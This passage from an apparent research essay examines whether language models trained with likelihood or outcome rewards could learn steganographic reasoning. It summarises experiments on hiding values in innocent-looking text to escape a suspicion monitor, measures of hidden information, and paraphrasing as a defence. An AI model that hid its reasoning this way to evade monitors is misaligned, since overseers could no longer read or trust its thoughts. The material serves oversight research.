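Here $p^{\ast}$ is the distribution of real text. If a weather report could equally well continue with "rain" or "sun", reasoning from the preceding text cannot determine which word the author chose. A policy that saw the target could copy it into the thought, openly or in code, and earn close to the highest possible likelihood reward without reasoning.

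Under either reward, the thought can contain only what the model has worked out from the context or remembers from training, including any memorised answers.

Suppose a model has worked out that an answer is 612. Ray (2022), in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, describes how the model might come to encode such information in its wording without any intent to deceive. Some word choices happen to correlate with success, training reinforces them, and later steps rely on them. Ray proposes experiments to look for this but doesn't report any.

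A commenter on the post asks why a model that has the answer wouldn't just write it openly. This is a good objection for both rewards, because neither penalises an open statement and the scorer can already read one. A code would have an advantage if something else penalised open statements, such as a monitor that lowers the reward for certain thoughts.

Hiding information in the choice between interchangeable words increases the KL penalty. If the pretrained model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", and the trained model always writes whichever word its code requires, each such choice adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the KL divergence, so ten hidden bits add 6.9. Another commenter corrects Ray's post on this point, since the post also suggests that a KL penalty would push hidden information into such choices, where it would not be penalized.

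At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty for those ten bits is 0.007, which is too small to discourage a useful code. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 6.9. This is more than an outcome reward of 0 or 1 could offset, and it equals the gain in log-likelihood from identifying one answer among 1,024 equally likely ones.

Openly stating one of 1,024 equally likely answers also incurs a penalty of 6.9 at $\beta = 1$. The penalty is smaller if the thought contains clear working, because the pretrained model then assigns the right answer a higher probability. So the anchor usually gives a code no advantage over plain language. A reply in the same discussion suggests an exception for ideas that the pretrained model would be unlikely to express openly, such as a newly invented concept.

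### Tight length limits

A length limit can discourage a model from spelling out its reasoning even if no one penalises what the thought says. The obvious way to stay within the limit is to use denser wording, which may produce visible shorthand rather than a hidden code. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a model with RLP under seven length limits, and average accuracy varied widely. The model scored 34.03% before training.

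| Maximum length in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 11.50% |
| 128 | 9.96% |
| 256 | 14.08% |
| 512 | 24.65% |
| 1,024 | 38.89% |
| 2,048 | 42.17% |
| 4,096 | 42.21% |

If the model had quickly developed an efficient shorthand under a tight limit, accuracy should have fallen less. But the experiment didn't examine the wording of the thoughts, so they may have become denser without becoming more useful.

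The lowest scores may also have little to do with the quality of the thoughts. On GPQA, a test with four options per question, the model trained with a 128-token limit scored 12.37%, about half the 25% expected from random guessing. Many of its responses probably never reached an answer the program could grade. If the same limit applied during testing, it could explain much of the drop.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a similar loss under an outcome reward. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token it wrote. After 50 steps, its responses to grade-school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the reward formula, shorter responses reduced the average penalty by 0.245, while lower accuracy reduced the average reward for correct answers by 0.183, so total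 reward rose even though the model reasoned less well. The model had evidently dropped material it needed, rather than just finding a shorter way to write it.

Short reasoning can remain readable. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a prompting method called Chain of Draft has models write brief notes in natural language, using as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens. This result doesn't show that training under a length limit would also produce concise, readable reasoning.

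The form of the penalty could make a difference. Most penalties count every token equally, so a rare word that carries a lot of information adds no more to the penalty than a common one. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) instead sets each token's penalty by its information content relative to a frozen base model. If this rule penalizes surprising words more, the model should gain less from dense shorthand.

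### Learning to reason in code

Having room for a code and a reason to use one doesn't mean that a model can learn it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested how easily models acquire three skills:

- Hidden messages: the model conceals values that it has received in ordinary-looking text.
- Openly encoded reasoning: the model works through a calculation in a format that people can't read, without trying to look innocent.
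- Hidden reasoning: the model works through a calculation inside text that appears to answer an unrelated question.

The calculations involved tracking a value, such as which of five cups hid a ball, through a series of updates. Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' usual chain of thought and studied their answers, so that failures couldn't be due to poor control over the chain of thought. GPT-5-mini, which was not given the codes, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

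| Method | Hidden messages | Openly encoded reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, eight models | Several models were accurate and inconspicuous | Only GPT-5.5 beat its own score without reasoning | No model beat its own score without reasoning on the cup task |
| Reinforcement learning, one model | Near-perfect within about 100 steps | Near-perfect almost immediately | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, with chance at 50% |
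| Supervised fine-tuning, six models | 300 to 2,100 steps | 200 steps or fewer | 900 to 10,200 steps in six of eleven tests, no success in the other five |

When hidden reasoning failed, models typically recorded the first few values correctly and did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models calculated those first values internally and then wrote them down, which would be a hidden message rather than hidden reasoning. They suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the network has to decode the last value, update it, encode the result and continue the unrelated text in a single pass. They didn't test this explanation.

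Hidden reasoning was much easier for models when the visible task was a repetitive packing puzzle with many arbitrary choices. With reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 100% in about 20 steps. When prompted with examples, GPT-5.5 used hidden reasoning to track a value through 24 updates with 92% accuracy, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues tested whether models were using the hidden values by changing one value partway through an answer and letting the model continue. After the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence, and most carried the error forward. This is good evidence that the models used the hidden text in their calculations, although altered text may also make a model behave unusually.

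#### What this implies for the two rewards

These experiments explicitly prompted or trained models to use codes, which neither an outcome reward nor a likelihood reward does by itself. The reinforcement learning runs also had no anchor. If a model struggles to learn hidden reasoning under those conditions, neither reward seems likely to produce it by accident in most kinds of text. This is less certain for the most capable models, which Schulz and colleagues tested only with prompts.

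The results for openly encoded reasoning are less reassuring. A reward that ignores readability gives a model no reason to make its thoughts look innocent, so the difficulty of disguising them offers little protection. Either reward could reinforce an unreadable format that made the answer more likely. These results suggest that learning to use such a format isn't hard, though not that a model would start using one without instruction or worked examples.

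Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of AI agents' work are full of arbitrary choices like those in the packing puzzle. Hidden reasoning may therefore be a greater risk in coding, where developers tend to use outcome rewards, but this would be because of the kind of text, not because the reward is sparse.

### Paying for partial success

A likelihood reward might make a code easier to find because it rewards even a code that only partly works. Suppose 1,024 answers are equally likely, and a thought conveys one bit about which is correct. The correct answer's probability doubles from 1/1,024 to 1/512, so its log-probability rises by 0.69. Each further bit adds the same amount. Under an outcome reward, a group of 16 sampled answers would include a correct one only 1.6% of the time without the code and 3.1% of the time with the first bit, so almost no groups would produce an update.

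A code can remain incomplete for thousands of training steps. In one of the supervised runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got more and more individual values right but didn't produce a fully correct sequence until step 4,300. The share of fully correct sequences stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. A reward given only for fully correct sequences would have had almost nothing to reinforce for most of that time.

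But plain language earns partial credit too. The thought "the answer is even" also conveys one bit and earns 0.69, in words the scorer can already use. Group advantages would favour the code only if it helped the scorer more than the plain thoughts in the same group. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect faster learning on hard questions, but a weaker reason to expect codes.

Partial credit for an answer also differs from partial credit for the steps that lead to it. If a model tracks a value that can be 0 or 1 through nine updates, with an independent 20% chance of an error at each, the final value is right only 50.5% of the time, although errors can cancel out. Even a graded reward on the final value would barely reflect that the model handles 80% of the updates correctly.

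Schulz and colleagues compared rewarding intermediate steps with rewarding answers on the packing puzzle. When the reward scored each of nine hidden values, the 35-billion-parameter model learned the task in about 20 training steps. When it scored only the final value, the model averaged 54% over 40 training steps, close to chance. Both versions also penalized suspicious-looking text.

A larger model, with 397 billion parameters, reached 100% by step 30 without such help, using a reward for the final value alone. It learned to record all the intermediate values even though it was not rewarded for doing so. Its answers were more suspicious, averaging 5.2 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for the smaller model at the end of its successful run.

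So partial credit can help a weaker model learn hidden reasoning, while a stronger one may manage without it. The experiment didn't test likelihood rewards directly, because the richer reward scored the hidden values themselves. A likelihood reward would have scored only the final value, and might well have left the smaller model stuck too. The prompt also explained the code, so the experiment doesn't show which reward would lead a model to invent one.

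A direct test would train the same model on the same targets, once with each reward, without suggesting a code to it. Long targets that contain intermediate results would be particularly informative, because a likelihood reward would give some credit for those steps. The test would only work if the model kept producing thoughts throughout training.

### Measuring hidden information

Such a test would also need a way to measure a code that nobody recognises. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose comparing how much a text helps two readers. The receiver may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted reader with similar abilities who doesn't.

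For each reader, usable information is the improvement in performance from seeing the thought $z$:

$$I = U(Y \mid X, Z) - U(Y \mid X)$$

Here $U$ is the best average score that the reader can achieve on a chosen task, $X$ is what the reader sees apart from the thought, and $Y$ is the correct answer. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements, and dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised version:

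$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{receiver}}}$$

If a thought raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 80% and the sentinel's from 40% to 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75. The sentinel misses three quarters of the receiver's gain in accuracy.

This way of counting information also explains how a thought written before the target is known can be informative about it. In Shannon's sense, such a thought adds no information about the target, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work everything out from the context. Real readers have limited computing power, so a thought can help them by saving them work.

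If the score is log-probability, the receiver's usable information closely resembles RLP's predictive gain. A developer who trains with a likelihood reward therefore already calculates something close to one of the gap's two terms, and could estimate the other by giving the same thoughts to a separate model. Anwar and colleagues prefer scores such as accuracy, because log-probabilities are hard to compare between models and vary with style.

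In controlled experiments, the gap reportedly varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's abilities. The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel and task, so a gap of zero doesn't rule out hidden information that is useful for something else. A thought that states the answer openly could also have a gap near zero, because the sentinel would only have to copy it.

A positive gap doesn't prove concealment either. Openly garbled text would produce one if the receiver could use it and the sentinel couldn't. That may be an advantage for research on legibility, since an experimenter could use human readers as the sentinel and measure how much of a thought's value they miss. But differences in ability between people and models would also affect the gap.

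### Paraphrasing as a defence

An earlier approach was to rewrite the text to remove hidden information. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to encode one intermediate result in an innocent-looking introduction. The model needed this result to work out a user's political views and agree with them. Agreement rose from 54% without intermediate reasoning to 80% with the code, although the model failed to learn the code properly in two of six runs. Randomly chosen introductions didn't increase agreement.

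Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing as a defence by writing programs that hid information in answers from several models, then having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the answers. In almost every case, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Long thoughts are still unsafe at that rate. A thought of 2,048 tokens is roughly 8 kilobytes, so about 24 bits could survive, more than enough to encode a whole number from 0 to 999. They suggest paraphrasing at several points during a long thought, so that each part passes on too little information for the next to continue the hidden reasoning.

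Developers could also paraphrase thoughts during training. Under a likelihood reward, the scorer would read the paraphrase, and under an outcome reward, the model would answer from it. Either way, a code that depended on exact wording would increase the reward much less. Information in the content itself, such as the choice of example, would be harder to remove this way.

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing barely affected the quality of maths answers but lowered scores on general instructions by about 8%. The paraphraser also has to be capable enough to preserve the reasoning but too weak to understand the hidden code and pass it on. They expect this to become harder if the models that write the thoughts become much more capable than the models developers trust to rewrite them.
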